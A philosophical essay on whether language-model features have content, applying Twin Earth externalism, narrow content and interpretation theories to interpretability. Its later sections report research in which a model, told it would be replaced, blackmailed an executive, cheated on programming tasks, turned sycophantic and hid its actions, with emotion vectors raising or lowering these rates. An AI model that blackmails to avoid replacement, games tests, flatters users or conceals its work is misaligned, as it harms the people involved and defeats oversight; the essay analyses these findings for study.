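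A match of this kind is weak evidence by itself. Williams remarks that distances between points in a frog's brain could, by chance, match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that a match between two models doesn't settle content either. They cite Gröger and colleagues, who corrected for the accidental matches that become more common in larger models and found that many reported similarities disappeared. The twin models on Earth and Twin Earth match perfectly, yet an externalist can still hold that they represent different liquids.

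Williams therefore requires that the model exploit the correspondence, which means in part that later processing must respond to the relation in question. Merullo and colleagues found a possible case in models that name capital cities. To get from "Poland" to "Warsaw", a model added a list of numbers to its activation, and adding the same list when the country was China made it answer "Beijing". The intervention often only moved the right city up the model's ranking, and it had no effect in 37 percent of cases.

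The correspondence must also explain why the model succeeds at its task, and training determines what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A pretrained model that produced "Warsaw" would still succeed, because that would remain the most probable next word, but a model fine-tuned to give true answers would fail if it did the same.

Even a pretrained model might use the facts to help predict text. It could work out the true capital and then adjust its prediction for an author who is bad at geography. Alternatively, it could rely on word statistics throughout. Williams proposes testing this with cases where the facts and the statistics differ, as they would if "Australia" appeared more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". A researcher would shift the activations to fit the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, then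 shift them to fit the word statistics instead, and compare how much each change improved the model's performance. Better performance would mean more probable text for a pretrained model and more accurate answers for a model fine-tuned on accuracy.

Chen and colleagues have done part of this. They pushed two models' activations for cities away from the correct latitude and longitude, and the models became worse at naming the country each city is in. But both models had only been pretrained, and the researchers scored them on true answers rather than probable ones. They also didn't try shifting the activations towards word statistics, so the result fits either explanation.

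Williams's test could distinguish facts from word statistics but not water from twin water, because ice, steam and rain are related to the liquid in the same way on both planets. Since the structure is the same, only history could distinguish the two liquids.

### One feature on four accounts

Consider a feature that is active when a passage is about water. In pretraining, it made words such as "boiled" and "drank" more probable in the right places. In fine-tuning, it helped the model to give answers about cooking and thirst that raters judged accurate. The four accounts give it different contents:

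| Account | After pretraining alone | After preference fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Possibly water, if predicting the text required tracking the liquid | Water, if fine-tuning kept the feature because it helped with accuracy |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | Which words occur with "water" | What people believe about water |
| Cojocariu | No liquid; the feature reflects how people use the word | Still no liquid; the connection to water belongs to the raters |
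| Williams | How water relates to ice, steam and so on, or how the words for them relate, whichever the model exploits | The same two candidates, with more reason to expect the real relations |

Coelho Mollo and Millière's account is harder to apply if the text comes from Earth and the raters live on Twin Earth. The text connects the feature to H₂O, but the rewarded answers were true of XYZ, so the account's two requirements pick out different liquids. Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider it possible that a model's contents match no human concept, because its training is so unlike a human life. "Water" would then be only the closest word for what the feature represents.

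### Swampman and weights of unknown origin

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning hits a swamp and, by chance, rearranges its matter into an exact physical copy of a person. The copy, called Swampman, behaves as the original would. But his internal states have no history of selection or learning, so classical teleosemantics implies that they have no content and that he isn't thinking about water even when he asks for it.

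The equivalent for a language model is a random-number generator that happens to produce exactly the weights of a trained model. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, the chance of this is 1 in 2^16,000,000,000, but it is possible. Every activation, probe score and output would be the same as in the trained model. According to a theory that requires a history of selection, the randomly generated model's "water" feature would represent nothing, even if amplifying it made the model write about rivers.

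Defenders of teleosemantics can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they usually aim to say what content really is, much as chemists say what water is, and that people's everyday judgments about who is thinking what don't make them experts on this. Swampman might pass for a thinker without being one, just as XYZ passes for water in daily life without being water. But the comparison has a weakness. Water's chemical structure explains how water behaves, whereas a trained model's history of selection explains how the model got its present weights but adds nothing to what those weights explain about what it will do next.

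Shea's view is less strict, according to Landau and Keren. Swampman's states have no settled content at first but acquire it as he learns from feedback. A model with fixed weights doesn't learn in that way, so weights that arose by luck might lack content even after years of use, unless learning from examples in a prompt is enough. If a developer instead generated many random weight files, tested them all and kept the one that worked, that would be selection, and the file's features could acquire functions from whatever they did to help it pass.

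Suppose a developer downloads a file of weights with no record of where it came from. If the model works, she can conclude that some kind of training produced the weights, because chance is very unlikely to have done so. On a selection theory, some of the features then probably have content. But she can't tell from the file which training it was. One company might have asked its raters to prefer true answers, while another asked them to prefer answers that agreed with its product manual, which happened to be correct about every question in the training. With the same text and the same ratings, both companies would end up with the same weights.

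On a selection theory, the features that fine-tuning kept in one company's model would have the function of tracking the facts, while those it kept in the other's would have the function of tracking the manual. Suppose the developer asks the model about something the manual gets wrong, and it gives the manual's answer. She could have predicted that answer from the weights alone, but she would need to see the company's instructions to its raters to know whether the model has failed at what its training selected it to do.

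## The view that internal structure supplies all the content interpretability needs

A developer who has a model's weights can work out what it will write without knowing which liquid filled the lakes when people wrote its training text. Some philosophers conclude that the content worth looking for must not depend on that liquid either. They call it narrow content, which depends only on what is inside a system, so exact duplicates must share it. Most of its defenders accept Putnam's and Burge's conclusions about ordinary content. They hold that a state has narrow content in addition to its wide content, which can differ between twins.

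Jerry Fodor argued for narrow content on causal grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* explains the argument with an astronaut on the Moon who easily lifts a 100-kilogram weight that someone on Earth can't move. The astronaut isn't stronger, because a fair comparison would put both people in the same place. Similarly, Oscar gets water when he turns on a tap and his twin gets XYZ, but either man would get the same liquid from the same tap. If content explains behaviour, and the twins have the same power to act, then the content that explains their behaviour should be the same too. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, likewise describes wide content as causally inert.

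Burge replied that we often classify things by what they do in their normal surroundings. A heart and an organ that normally pumps waste would be different organs even if a surgeon could swap them. His reply shows that wide content can belong in a good explanation, but not that anyone needs it to predict what a model will write, since the twin models' "water" activations have the same effect on every output.

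### Two definitions of narrow content

Fodor defined narrow content as a function, a rule that takes a system's surroundings and returns a wide content:

wide content = N(surroundings)

The surroundings include those in which the system acquired the state, since Oscar would go on thinking about water for at least a while after a trip to Twin Earth. For the water feature of the twin models,

N(trained on text from Earth) = H₂O

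N(trained on text from Twin Earth) = XYZ

Both models have the same N, because they have the same weights. They differ only in the surroundings that go into it.

Working out the values of N requires a theory of wide content, which the definition doesn't supply. Suppose a model's training text comes from Earth and its raters live on Twin Earth. N returns H₂O if the history of the words determines wide content, and XYZ if the ratings do. Two researchers with different theories of wide content could therefore agree about everything inside the model and still disagree about its narrow content.

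*The Components of Content* (Chalmers 2002) defines narrow content without relying on wide content. It uses scenarios, where a scenario is a complete way the world might be, as far as anyone could tell by reasoning alone, with one individual and one time marked as its centre. A concept's primary intension is a function that takes a scenario and returns whatever the concept picks out if that scenario turns out to be actual. For example, if you discovered that the lakes around you had always held XYZ, you should conclude that water is XYZ, and likewise for H₂O. The primary intension of "water" roughly picks out the main clear, drinkable liquid in the oceans and lakes around the person at the centre. Chalmers warns that any such description is only approximate, and that the content is the full pattern of what the concept picks out across all scenarios.

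The table applies both definitions to the thought "there is water in this glass", assuming for simplicity that the thinker learned the word "water" near the lakes in question.

| Liquid in the surrounding lakes | Glass of H₂O | Glass of XYZ | Glass of sulphuric acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₂O | True | False | False |
| XYZ | False | True | False |

For Fodor, training on Earth selects the first row, which gives the wide content of the Earth model's thought, while training on Twin Earth selects the second row. For Chalmers, each of the six cells is a scenario, and the narrow content is the whole table. The twin models share the whole table on either definition.

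Chalmers treats Burge's arthritis case the same way. The patient wants to use "arthritis" as his community does, so if he learned that doctors around him applied it to ailments of the thigh, he should accept that arthritis can occur there. His counterpart in the other community should reason as he does. For both men, the concept picks out whatever the people around them call "arthritis", and the two communities use the word for different things.

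A researcher could try to measure part of a primary intension by describing scenarios to a model. She might tell a model trained on text from before 1750 that chemists have found XYZ in every lake and well, and ask whether the lakes contain water. The twins would give the same answer. However, Chalmers defines primary intensions by what an ideal reasoner should conclude, so a careless answer from the model wouldn't settle its primary intension.

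It is also unclear what to put at the centre of a model's scenario. A person is in a definite place, near certain lakes. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, ask where a language model is, such that its word "here" could name its location. The computers that run it may be in Norway while its user is in Brazil, and the people who wrote its training text lived all over the world. The Earth-trained model at a reservoir on Twin Earth has a concept that picks out H₂O if the centre is among the writers, and XYZ if it is among the reservoir's staff. The primary intension is the same in both cases, but it doesn't pick out a liquid until somebody chooses a centre.

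### Chalmers's three replies to externalism

The twin models show that a tool can't report wide content if it examines only the model. Chalmers considers this objection in his work on interpretability and gives three replies.

One option is to add whatever facts are known about the surroundings to the tool's input. But an interpreter in 1750 could have known who wrote every page of the training text without knowing what the liquid in the lakes was made of.

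Another reply is to settle for narrow content, which Chalmers thinks may be enough for many of interpretability's purposes. It can even be more informative than wide content, as Kripke's puzzle about Pierre shows. Pierre grows up in France and believes what he hears about a pretty city called "Londres". Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours and concludes that London is not pretty. He never realises that the two names refer to the same city. His two beliefs contradict each other in their wide content, but in their narrow content they are sensible and compatible, since one is about a faraway city and the other is about the grimy one he lives in.

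Language models could easily be in Pierre's position. Chalmers reports that when researchers edit a model's stored facts, the model seems to treat "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. A list of such a model's beliefs that used only wide content might attribute a contradiction to it without showing that French questions elicit one belief and English questions the other.

The remaining reply is a compromise in which the interpreter uses facts about the surroundings where she has them and a relatively narrow description where she doesn't. Chalmers suggests writing "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water", and expects this to lose little explanatory power. A developer who reads that somebody has filled a kettle with "the clear liquid around here" can predict "boiled" as well as one who reads "water".

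"Relatively narrow" makes sense if narrowness comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes. One content is narrower than another if we have to imagine a stranger world to find a duplicate that lacks it. The duplicate on Twin Earth already lacks the content "water". That duplicate still has the content "the clear liquid around here", but a duplicate on a planet where people use "liquid" for very fine powders would lack it.

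### Content as a role among other states

Neither definition says what it is about a model's insides that gives a feature its narrow content. A popular answer is its conceptual role, meaning the part it plays in reasoning. The philosopher Ned Block set out this approach in 1986. It works best for logical words. Suppose that a thinker has a symbol * and behaves as follows:

1. When she believes P and believes Q, she tends to believe P*Q.
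2. When she believes P*Q, she tends to believe P.
3. When she believes P*Q, she tends to believe Q.

If someone uses the symbol * the way we use "and", it is natural to say that * means "and" because she uses it that way. The role of "water" is far more complicated, with links to thirst, rain and ice, and the expectation that a heated kettle will boil. The twin models have all the same links, so their "water" features have the same role.

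Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend this kind of view for language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They point out that many words we understand perfectly well have no obvious referent. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, places their view among five common positions:

- Language models have only syntax, which concerns how words are arranged.
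- They have inferential meaning, which consists in relations between expressions, but their words don't refer to anything. This is Piantadosi and Hill's view.
- Their words also refer, because relations among their internal states match relations among things.
- Their words refer because they belong to human chains of use.
- Only chatbots trained on human feedback can refer.

Søgaard thinks people who hold the first position would accept the second if pressed, because models can't have memorised every inference they draw. To infer that somebody who bought a car also bought a vehicle, a model needs something that links cars to vehicles. He defends a sixth position, on which reference can come from internal structure as well as from chains of use.

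Conceptual role has two well-known problems. If every link counts towards a feature's role, almost any change in what a model has learned changes the content of almost every feature. A short round of training on recipes would slightly change what "water" means. A defender can count only the important links, but then has to say which ones are important.

The other problem is that a role by itself doesn't make anything true or false. The thought "the kettle contains water" leads to the same further thoughts whether the kettle contains H₂O, XYZ or nothing. Block himself asked whether narrow content is really content. He was confident only that a role helps determine content together with the thinker's surroundings, and an externalist can accept that.

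Baggio and Murphy defend a stronger internalism about human language. They accept that causal history matters for a limited class of words, such as names. But they point out that chains of use for "democracy" or "love" lead back to human concepts, since there is no object for them to reach. On their view, a word is a set of instructions for the speaker's cognitive systems. In one of their examples, John and James hunt each other through the woods. We might say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. If both descriptions are of a single event, that event seems to be both skilful and not skilful. Baggio and Murphy infer that such sentences describe how people think about the event, rather than properties of the event itself.

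These examples are a good reason not to apply the inheritance view to every word. But they don't help anyone find content in a model's weights, because Baggio and Murphy think current models lack the cognitive systems that the instructions are for. In their view, a model's words lack the kind of meaning ours have, whether externalism or internalism is correct.

### Aligning separately trained systems

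The third position on Søgaard's list is that structure alone can determine what a state refers to. The best evidence for it comes from experiments that align the internal spaces of separately trained systems.

In the simplest kind of experiment, researchers train one system on English text and another on Spanish. Each system gives every word a vector, which marks a point in its internal space. The researchers start with a few known translations, such as the numerals from 1 to 50 or a few dozen loan words. They then look for the rotation W that makes the sum of

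‖Wx − y‖²

over the known pairs as small as possible, where x is the vector for an English word and y is the vector for its Spanish translation. If the two clouds of points have similar shapes, the rotation also brings together words that weren't on the list. "Water" ends up near "agua", though nobody told either system that the two are connected.

Later methods need no known translations. Researchers train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell rotated English vectors from Spanish ones. They adjust the rotation until the discriminator fails, then refine it using the word pairs that match best. In 2018 Alexis Conneau and colleagues used this method to find a correct Spanish translation for about 80 percent of their English test words, roughly the same as when they started with 5,000 known pairs. For Chinese, the figure was only about a third.

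Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to translate between the vectors that different models produce for whole passages, again without paired examples. The translated vectors had a similarity of up to 0.92 to the real ones, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Søgaard also describes work by Jiaang Li and colleagues, who aligned language models with image models using very little supervision, even though the two kinds of model had different designs, tasks and training data.

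Søgaard argues that if language models had learned only syntax or relations between words, nobody could extract a dictionary from them without known translations. Since researchers can, Søgaard concludes that the models must have learned more. The first step is doubtful, because English and Spanish speakers both write about drinking water, boiling it and swimming in it, so the relations between words should be similar in the two languages. The alignment method uses only these relations. Piantadosi and Hill could therefore accept every result and still say that the models have meaning without reference.

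Søgaard's conclusion is more modest than this argument suggests. He distinguishes strong reference, to the world itself, from weak reference, to some representation of the world, such as the states of an image model. He says the experiments support only weak reference.

### Cats on mats and cherries on trees

In 1981 Putnam argued that structure leaves strong reference almost completely undetermined. He tried to show that even if we knew, for every sentence of a language, whether it would be true in each possible world, we still couldn't tell what the individual words refer to. He began with "a cat is on a mat" and introduced two words, "cat\*" and "mat\*", that apply to different things depending on what the world is like.

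| What the world is like | "Cat\*" applies to | "Mat\*" applies to | "A cat is on a mat" | "A cat\* is on a mat\*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | Cherries | Trees | True | True |
| A cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree | Cats | Mats | True | True |
| No cat is on a mat | Cherries | Quarks | False | False, since no cherry is on a quark |

"A cat is on a mat" and "a cat\* is on a mat\*" have the same truth value in every possible world, though "cat\*" applies to cherries in ours. If our word "cat" had meant "cat\*" and our word "mat" had meant "mat\*", we would have been talking about cherries, but we would have called "a cat is on a mat" true in exactly the same circumstances.

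The trick works for a whole language at once. Suppose π is any rule that shuffles objects, pairing each one with exactly one object. If a name referred to x, it now refers to π(x), and if a predicate was true of x, it is now true of π(x). Every simple sentence keeps its truth value because we moved the name and the predicate together. For example, if π swaps Paris and the Moon, "Paris" now refers to the Moon and "is in France" is now true of the Moon, so "Paris is in France" is still true.

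We can apply the same shuffling to a model's features. The distance between the "water" and "ice" features might match the similarity between water and ice, but it would also match an equally precise relation between cherries and quarks if we were free to invent one.

The natural reply is that we can't invent relations, and that once they are fixed, real structures are too asymmetrical to allow many rival assignments. Suppose a model's features for water, ice and steam are separated by distances of 2 between water and ice, 3 between water and steam, and 4 between ice and steam, and that the real differences between the substances stand in the same proportions. There are six ways to assign the features to the substances, but only one matches all three distances. If water were equally far from ice and steam, we could swap ice and steam and the distances would still match. With thousands of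 features, such swaps should be rare. The success of alignment without known translations supports this, because the method couldn't have found the right rotation if many others had fitted equally well. The poorer result for Chinese shows that actual spaces match only roughly.

Søgaard gives a version of this reply to a similar objection that the mathematician Max Newman made in 1928. In a language model, the measure of distance is fixed before anyone looks for a match, and we can recognise many of the relations, such as distance in time, so a match between a model and the world is a real discovery.

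Fixing the measure of distance inside a model doesn't determine which relations in the world it has to match. In *Putnam's Paradox*, David Lewis argued that Putnam's reasoning fails. He mainly suggested that some groupings are more natural than others, and that when two groups would both fit a word, the word refers to the more natural one. Cats, for example, are a more natural group than cat\*s. This restriction is plausible, and it rules out cherries. But it depends on how things outside the model resemble each other, so anyone who relies on it has given up the claim that structure *alone* fixes reference.

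### Why alignment cannot separate the twins

Even with this restriction, H₂O and XYZ are equally good candidates for what the water feature represents. Both are natural kinds, and each is related in the same way to its own planet's ice, rain and kettles.

Suppose each planet also trains an image model on photographs taken through the same kind of camera. The two liquids look the same, so the photographs can match pixel for pixel and the image models can have the same weights. The activations of the text and image models are then the same on both planets, so a measure of how well they align gives the same score on both. Earth's text model would align with Twin Earth's image model exactly as well as it aligns with Earth's. A high score suggests that the text and the photographs come from worlds with the same structure, and both planets have that structure.

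A third system could learn from laboratory measurements of both liquids and have a separate state for each. Apart from those measurements, both states would relate in the same way to drinking, rivers and steam. Even with better instruments, a researcher trying to align the text model's "water" with this system would have no reason to choose one state over the other, because nothing in the text bears on the difference.

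Søgaard finds it absurd that identical models could differ in meaning. He imagines that one company trains a copy of a model to be non-sexist, another trains a copy to be socialist, and the two copies end up with the same weights. He asks whether the same output from each would mean something different. For most outputs, the obvious answer is no. But both copies learned from the same text, and the difference in their training seems to have no bearing on what their words are about. In the Twin Earth case, the training texts come from people who drank different liquids, and Putnam's arguments concern that sort of difference.

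Another of his examples is a better argument that history isn't enough. Two models learn from the same text but start from different random weights. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", the first because it has learned that people slam doors and the second only because it associates Benny with doors. Their words have the same history, so history can't explain why the first model seems to understand the sentence better. We have to look inside the models to find out which one has learned what slamming is.

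### Stating narrow content in words

If twins share a narrow content, an interpreter should be able to write it down. The obvious way is to use a description, such as "the clear, odourless liquid that fills the lakes around here", but "liquid", "lake" and perhaps even "clear" may have wide contents too. Replacing "liquid" with a description of liquids would introduce more words with the same problem. If wide content is as common as Burge thinks, the interpreter may never reach a description made only of narrow terms.

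Chalmers tries to avoid this by describing scenarios only in terms whose meaning no Twin Earth story can change, along with "I", "now" and similar words to mark the scenario's centre. This excludes most names, words for natural kinds and any word that a speaker uses with deference to other speakers. He supposes an idealised language with enough such terms, but critics doubt that one is possible.

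Fodor accepted that narrow content, as he defined it, can't be put into words, because an English phrase that stated it would need to have the same content, and English phrases have wide content. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich quotes Fodor's admission that he was offering, in a sense, a "no content" account of narrow content. Fodor later gave up the idea that psychology needs narrow content.

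Valerie Walker and Stephen Stich separately suggested a notation to get around the difficulty. "[Water]" would stand for what a state about water shares with the corresponding states of all its owner's duplicates. This gives us a way to write narrow content down, but it puts too many states under one label. A chemist and a child both think about water, so both would have the narrow content [water], although they reason about it very differently. The water states of a small model trained on ships' logs and a large one trained on chemistry textbooks would also get the same label.

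Interpretability researchers, unlike philosophers writing about people, can publish the direction w, the texts that activate it most and the results of every intervention on it. This would identify the feature's role very precisely without calling it "water", but it would be of little use to an auditor who wants a one-sentence account of what the model is representing.

A verbalizer writes such sentences, but in ordinary language. Twin Earth's verbalizer would also write "the clear liquid around here", and readers on both planets would understand the phrase correctly. On the planet where "liquid" covers fine powders, the same phrase could mislead a visitor from Earth. The phrase is narrow enough for a researcher worried only about XYZ. To allow for the powders too, she would have to replace "liquid" and then check every word in the replacement.

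## Whether a developer's label fixes content or only reports it

A developer's label could help fix the content of a model's internal states, as a town council's sign can make "Mill Lane" the name of a street. It could also only report that content, and be mistaken, as when a botanist labels a beech "elm". Which of these it does depends largely on when it is applied. When a rater prefers one answer to another during training, the next update changes the model's weights, so the rater's label becomes part of the model's history. An interpretive label is applied after training and changes nothing in the model. On any theory that traces content to history, a feature's content is settled before a researcher names it, so her label can only be right or wrong about that content.

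A researcher's label for a model's internal state can become part of a later model's history. Suppose a researcher labels a direction "desperate", and the developer trains the next version to keep activity along it low. The label has helped shape the new model, but that doesn't make the label true. If the direction really tracked a shortage of time, the developer has trained the new model not to track shortages of time.

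### How Anthropic found "desperate"

The direction comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers began with 171 English words for emotions, including "desperate", "calm" and "nostalgic". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics about a character who feels that emotion, without using the word or any direct synonym. They found each direction by a form of difference-in-means, comparing activations on one emotion's stories, from the 50th token on, with the average across all the emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues.

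The researchers' choice of word therefore determined which direction they computed. Starting from "cornered" might have given them a slightly different one in the same model. Training had much larger effects. The stage that turned the model into an assistant made vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active just before its replies, and vectors such as "playful" less active.

There is evidence that the vector labeled "desperate" carries information about desperation and that the model uses it. The vector makes the model more likely to output words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". In one test, an AI assistant learns from company emails that a new system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed Kyle in 22 percent of runs. Adding a small amount of the vector raised this to 72 percent, and subtracting the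 same amount lowered it to zero. The vector clearly has something to do with desperation, but theories of content disagree about what else is needed for the label to be correct.

### Content as the best interpretation

In the 1970s Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how an interpreter starting from scratch could work out what somebody believes, wants and means. Davidson called this radical interpretation. As Chalmers explains, Davidson's interpreter can use only behaviour, while Lewis's has all the physical facts about a man called Karl and must "solve for the rest". Some philosophers add that for Karl to have a belief is just for the best interpretation to assign it to him. The best interpretation is, roughly, the one that makes him most reasonable and most often right.

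For an interpretationist, attribution is part of what content is, but no single person's attribution settles it. A researcher who labels a state "desperate" is proposing one part of an interpretation of the whole model, and she is wrong if a rival interpretation does better. Interpretationism differs from historical theories when two labels do equally well. Suppose "desperate" and "out of options" both fit everything about the model that an interpreter may consider. If the interpreter may not consider the model's training, a historical theorist could still say that the training favours one label. An interpretationist would say that no further fact could make either label wrong.

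Radical interpretation can still give the twin models different contents. An interpreter on Earth makes the model's statements about local lakes true by taking "water" to mean H₂O, and one on Twin Earth does so by taking it to mean XYZ. This works only if the interpreter may consider where the model's text came from or who uses it. Davidson restricts the interpreter to evidence from behaviour, which makes considering these facts harder when a system only exchanges text.

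Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, doubt that the method could start on some AI systems. An interpreter using it looks for beliefs, desires and rational action, and a system may have none of these. They add that people build such systems to satisfy their own desires, so an interpreter might be able to use the builders' desires instead.

### What the designers intended

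*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a language model's names refer derivatively, because its designers built it to produce true sentences. It compares the model to a thermostat, which has no desires but whose display of 70.3 °F is still true or false. In another example, a father and son called Samuel share an email account, and a bank sends an automatic message addressed to "Samuel". The name refers to only one of them, though nobody at the bank was thinking of either.

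The essay rejects Koch's view that training connects a model to human chains of use. It treats training as gathering data about which words follow which, much as someone could count the "and"s in Kant without caring what Kant meant. The evidence for this is thin, since it includes ChatGPT's own account of how it works. The essay also accepts that a model produced by accident, without training on human writing, would produce no true statements. Human writing therefore still matters on this view, but the designers' purposes connect the model's words to the world.

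This can give a different result from the inheritance view. If developers on Earth unknowingly trained a model on Twin Earth's text, they would still intend it to give people on Earth true information. Its word "water" might then refer to H₂O, even though every author in its training data used the word for XYZ.

The argument works less well for activations. Samuel filled in a form at the bank, and somebody wired the thermostat's display to a sensor, but nobody at Anthropic set up any part of Claude to represent desperation. Sofroniew and colleagues think that the model largely acquired its emotion vectors in pretraining, and that it could have come to portray an emotional assistant without any developer intending it. A general intention for a model to tell the truth doesn't determine what any one direction is for.

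Intentions better explain what the researchers' own instruments mean. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using emotion vectors to monitor models while they run. If engineers connect the "desperate" vector to an alarm, the alarm means that the model is representing desperation, because they built it to mean that. Setting off the alarm doesn't give the activation that meaning, just as setting off a smoke detector doesn't make burnt toast mean "fire."

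Even for instruments, a user's intentions are not enough to determine what the instrument represents. Ruyant gives the example of someone who tries to find her way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon. She is misusing a map of Lisbon, which would be impossible if her intention made it a map of Brussels. Ruyant favours the view that norms of appropriate use, set by the makers or by established practice, determine what a map or model represents.

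### Which community a model defers to

Burge's arthritis argument relies on a community as well as history. Paul Boghossian's *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989) puts the argument in terms of living in a community and deferring to it. The people who taught Burge's patient the word "arthritis", who correct him and who talk to him every day all belong to the same community. For a model, they can be different groups. Authors supplied the words, raters corrected the answers, the developer chose the authors and instructed the raters, and users talk to the finished model.

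Raters seem to correct the model much as the doctor corrects the patient. But the patient accepts the correction because he wants to use the word as others do, whereas a rating changes the model's weights whether or not anything in the model amounts to accepting it. Raters could therefore help to fix a feature's content even if the model does not defer to them.

Conversation is closer to Burge's case. A user can tell a chatbot that arthritis affects only the joints, and the chatbot may retract a claim about arthritis in the thigh. But chatbots also retract correct claims. When Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the model would stand by an answer or give in to the user, adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made it more sycophantic. Burge's patient didn't defer to his doctor out of affection, and he would presumably have ignored a taxi driver who told him that arthritis was a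 rash. A model would be much closer to deferring if it accepted corrections about "arthritis" only from medical authorities.

Cappelen and Dever argue that externalism about a language depends on its speakers' habits. People happen to defer to experts and to care who stands at the start of a name's history. If they did neither, the externalist arguments would fail for their language. A developer might then be able to change what fixes a model's content by training it to stop deferring. A defender of the inheritance view could reply that the people who wrote the training text already deferred to experts, so the model's own habits don't matter unless it starts to use a word in its own way.

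### Contents with no human word

So far every candidate label has been an ordinary word, but a state's content might not match any word people have. Cappelen and Dever imagine asking an AI system why people in a community are dying younger. The system draws on medical records, weather data and much else, and picks out one factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor could be an unnamed disease, or something that doesn't fit "disease", "violence" or any other category we use.

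They suggest that people could still communicate with such a system, in a looser sense, by finding a content of their own that corresponds to the system's. "I am in pain" doesn't mean the same as "ouch", but it is a useful substitute because it reports what "ouch" expresses.

People could also coin a word for the system's category. Someone might define "gloobish" as "having whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes". Because this label takes its content from the system, it can't be wrong, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. The word would be more useful if it came to mean the feature itself, as "elm" means elms even for people who can't recognise one. Cappelen and Dever aren't sure that people can defer to a machine in the way this would require.

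They don't accept every account of what gives a thing content, however. Someone might claim that his pet rock means that it's snowing, because rocks get their content from the positions of their quartz crystals. He would have to explain why crystals should give a rock any content at all.

The label "desperate" may only nearly match what the vector represents. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the model may represent situations, such as having fewer and fewer options and no workable way forward. The "desperate" vector would then be the part of this representation that lines up with a human word. People in such situations are often desperate, in life and in stories, so averaging over stories would find a direction whether the model represents the emotion or the situation. Ostertag's objection about water and oxygen has the same form, because the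 training text usually contained both candidates together.

Peiris points to programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. When Sofroniew and colleagues went from subtracting the "desperate" vector to adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 percent to about 70 percent. Yet in the example they describe, the model's writing showed no sign of desperation, and Peiris argues that real desperation should have been visible. The lack of visible desperation is weak evidence, because people can act out of desperation without showing it, and in the blackmail test the same vector did make the model's written reasoning frantic.

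Peiris also proposes applying the emotion vectors to episodes in which Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, hid what it was doing. If the vectors were flat while features for concealment were strongly active, the list of 171 emotion words would be missing something important, but "desperate" could still be the right word for its own vector. Stories that separate the two candidates would test that more directly, such as one about a prisoner who calmly accepts that there is no way out and another about a man who panics over a lost key even though he has three spares.

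### Whose desperation it is

Even if "desperate" is the right adjective, the label doesn't specify who is desperate. In another version of the blackmail test, the vector was strongly active while the model read Kyle's plea to a colleague, "I'm begging you to keep this private." It was active again when the model, playing an assistant called Alex, worked out that it had seven minutes before Kyle's restrictions took effect.

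Sofroniew and colleagues looked for emotion vectors specific to the assistant and didn't find any. They used dialogues in which the two speakers' emotions varied independently. One set of vectors represented the current speaker's emotion, and another, nearly orthogonal set represented the other speaker's emotion. The vectors stayed much the same when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with ordinary characters' names.

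The original vectors resemble the set for the present speaker. "Desperate" therefore works a little like "I", which refers to whoever says it. The comparison isn't perfect, because the "terrified" vector was active on a user's own words when he wrote that he felt great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose. The researchers take this to reflect the model's assessment of the situation, and Peiris suggests something similar about the vectors in general.

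The vectors also don't seem to record a lasting mood. The researchers trained a separate classifier to detect a character's emotion even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. It did far better than chance on new examples of the same kinds, but the passages of ordinary text that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training examples, so they did not treat it as a detector of lasting emotional states.

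Anthropic's summary compares the model to an actor whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance. Representing Alex's desperation could lead the model to write a threatening email even if nothing in the model was desperate, and the researchers don't claim that the model feels anything. An auditor who writes "the model was desperate" therefore goes beyond the vector's label. The vector is evidence that the model represented someone's desperation, but that desperation may not have been the model's own.

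### Reports by a copy of the model

A verbalizer can produce sentences like the auditor's, and it starts as a copy of the model it describes, so its text looks somewhat like a person's report of her own thoughts. Externalists have had to explain how such reports can be reliable. If Oscar's thought is about H₂O only because of what fills the lakes, he would seemingly have to test the lakes to find out what he is thinking.

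Burge answered in 1988 that he doesn't. *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) explains the answer using judgments such as "I think, with this very thought, that writing requires concentration". Making such a judgment makes it true, because the person has to think the thought to make the judgment. When Oscar judges that he is thinking that water is wet, he is thinking about water in that same judgment. Whatever makes it the case that his thought is about H₂O also makes it the case that his report is about H₂O. His twin makes the matching judgment about XYZ and is also right.

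A verbalizer has only part of this advantage. It shares its pretraining with the model under study, so if the model's activation is about H₂O because of the history of the pretraining text, the verbalizer's word "water" should refer to H₂O for the same reason. This assumes that later training hasn't changed what the verbalizer's words refer to.

Oscar's report can't misidentify his thought, because the thought is part of the report. The verbalizer describes another system's activation, and writing the description doesn't make it true. If the activation represents a mouse and the verbalizer writes "rabbit", the label is wrong. Shared history can keep a verbalizer from naming the wrong liquid in a Twin Earth case, but it doesn't prevent this kind of error.

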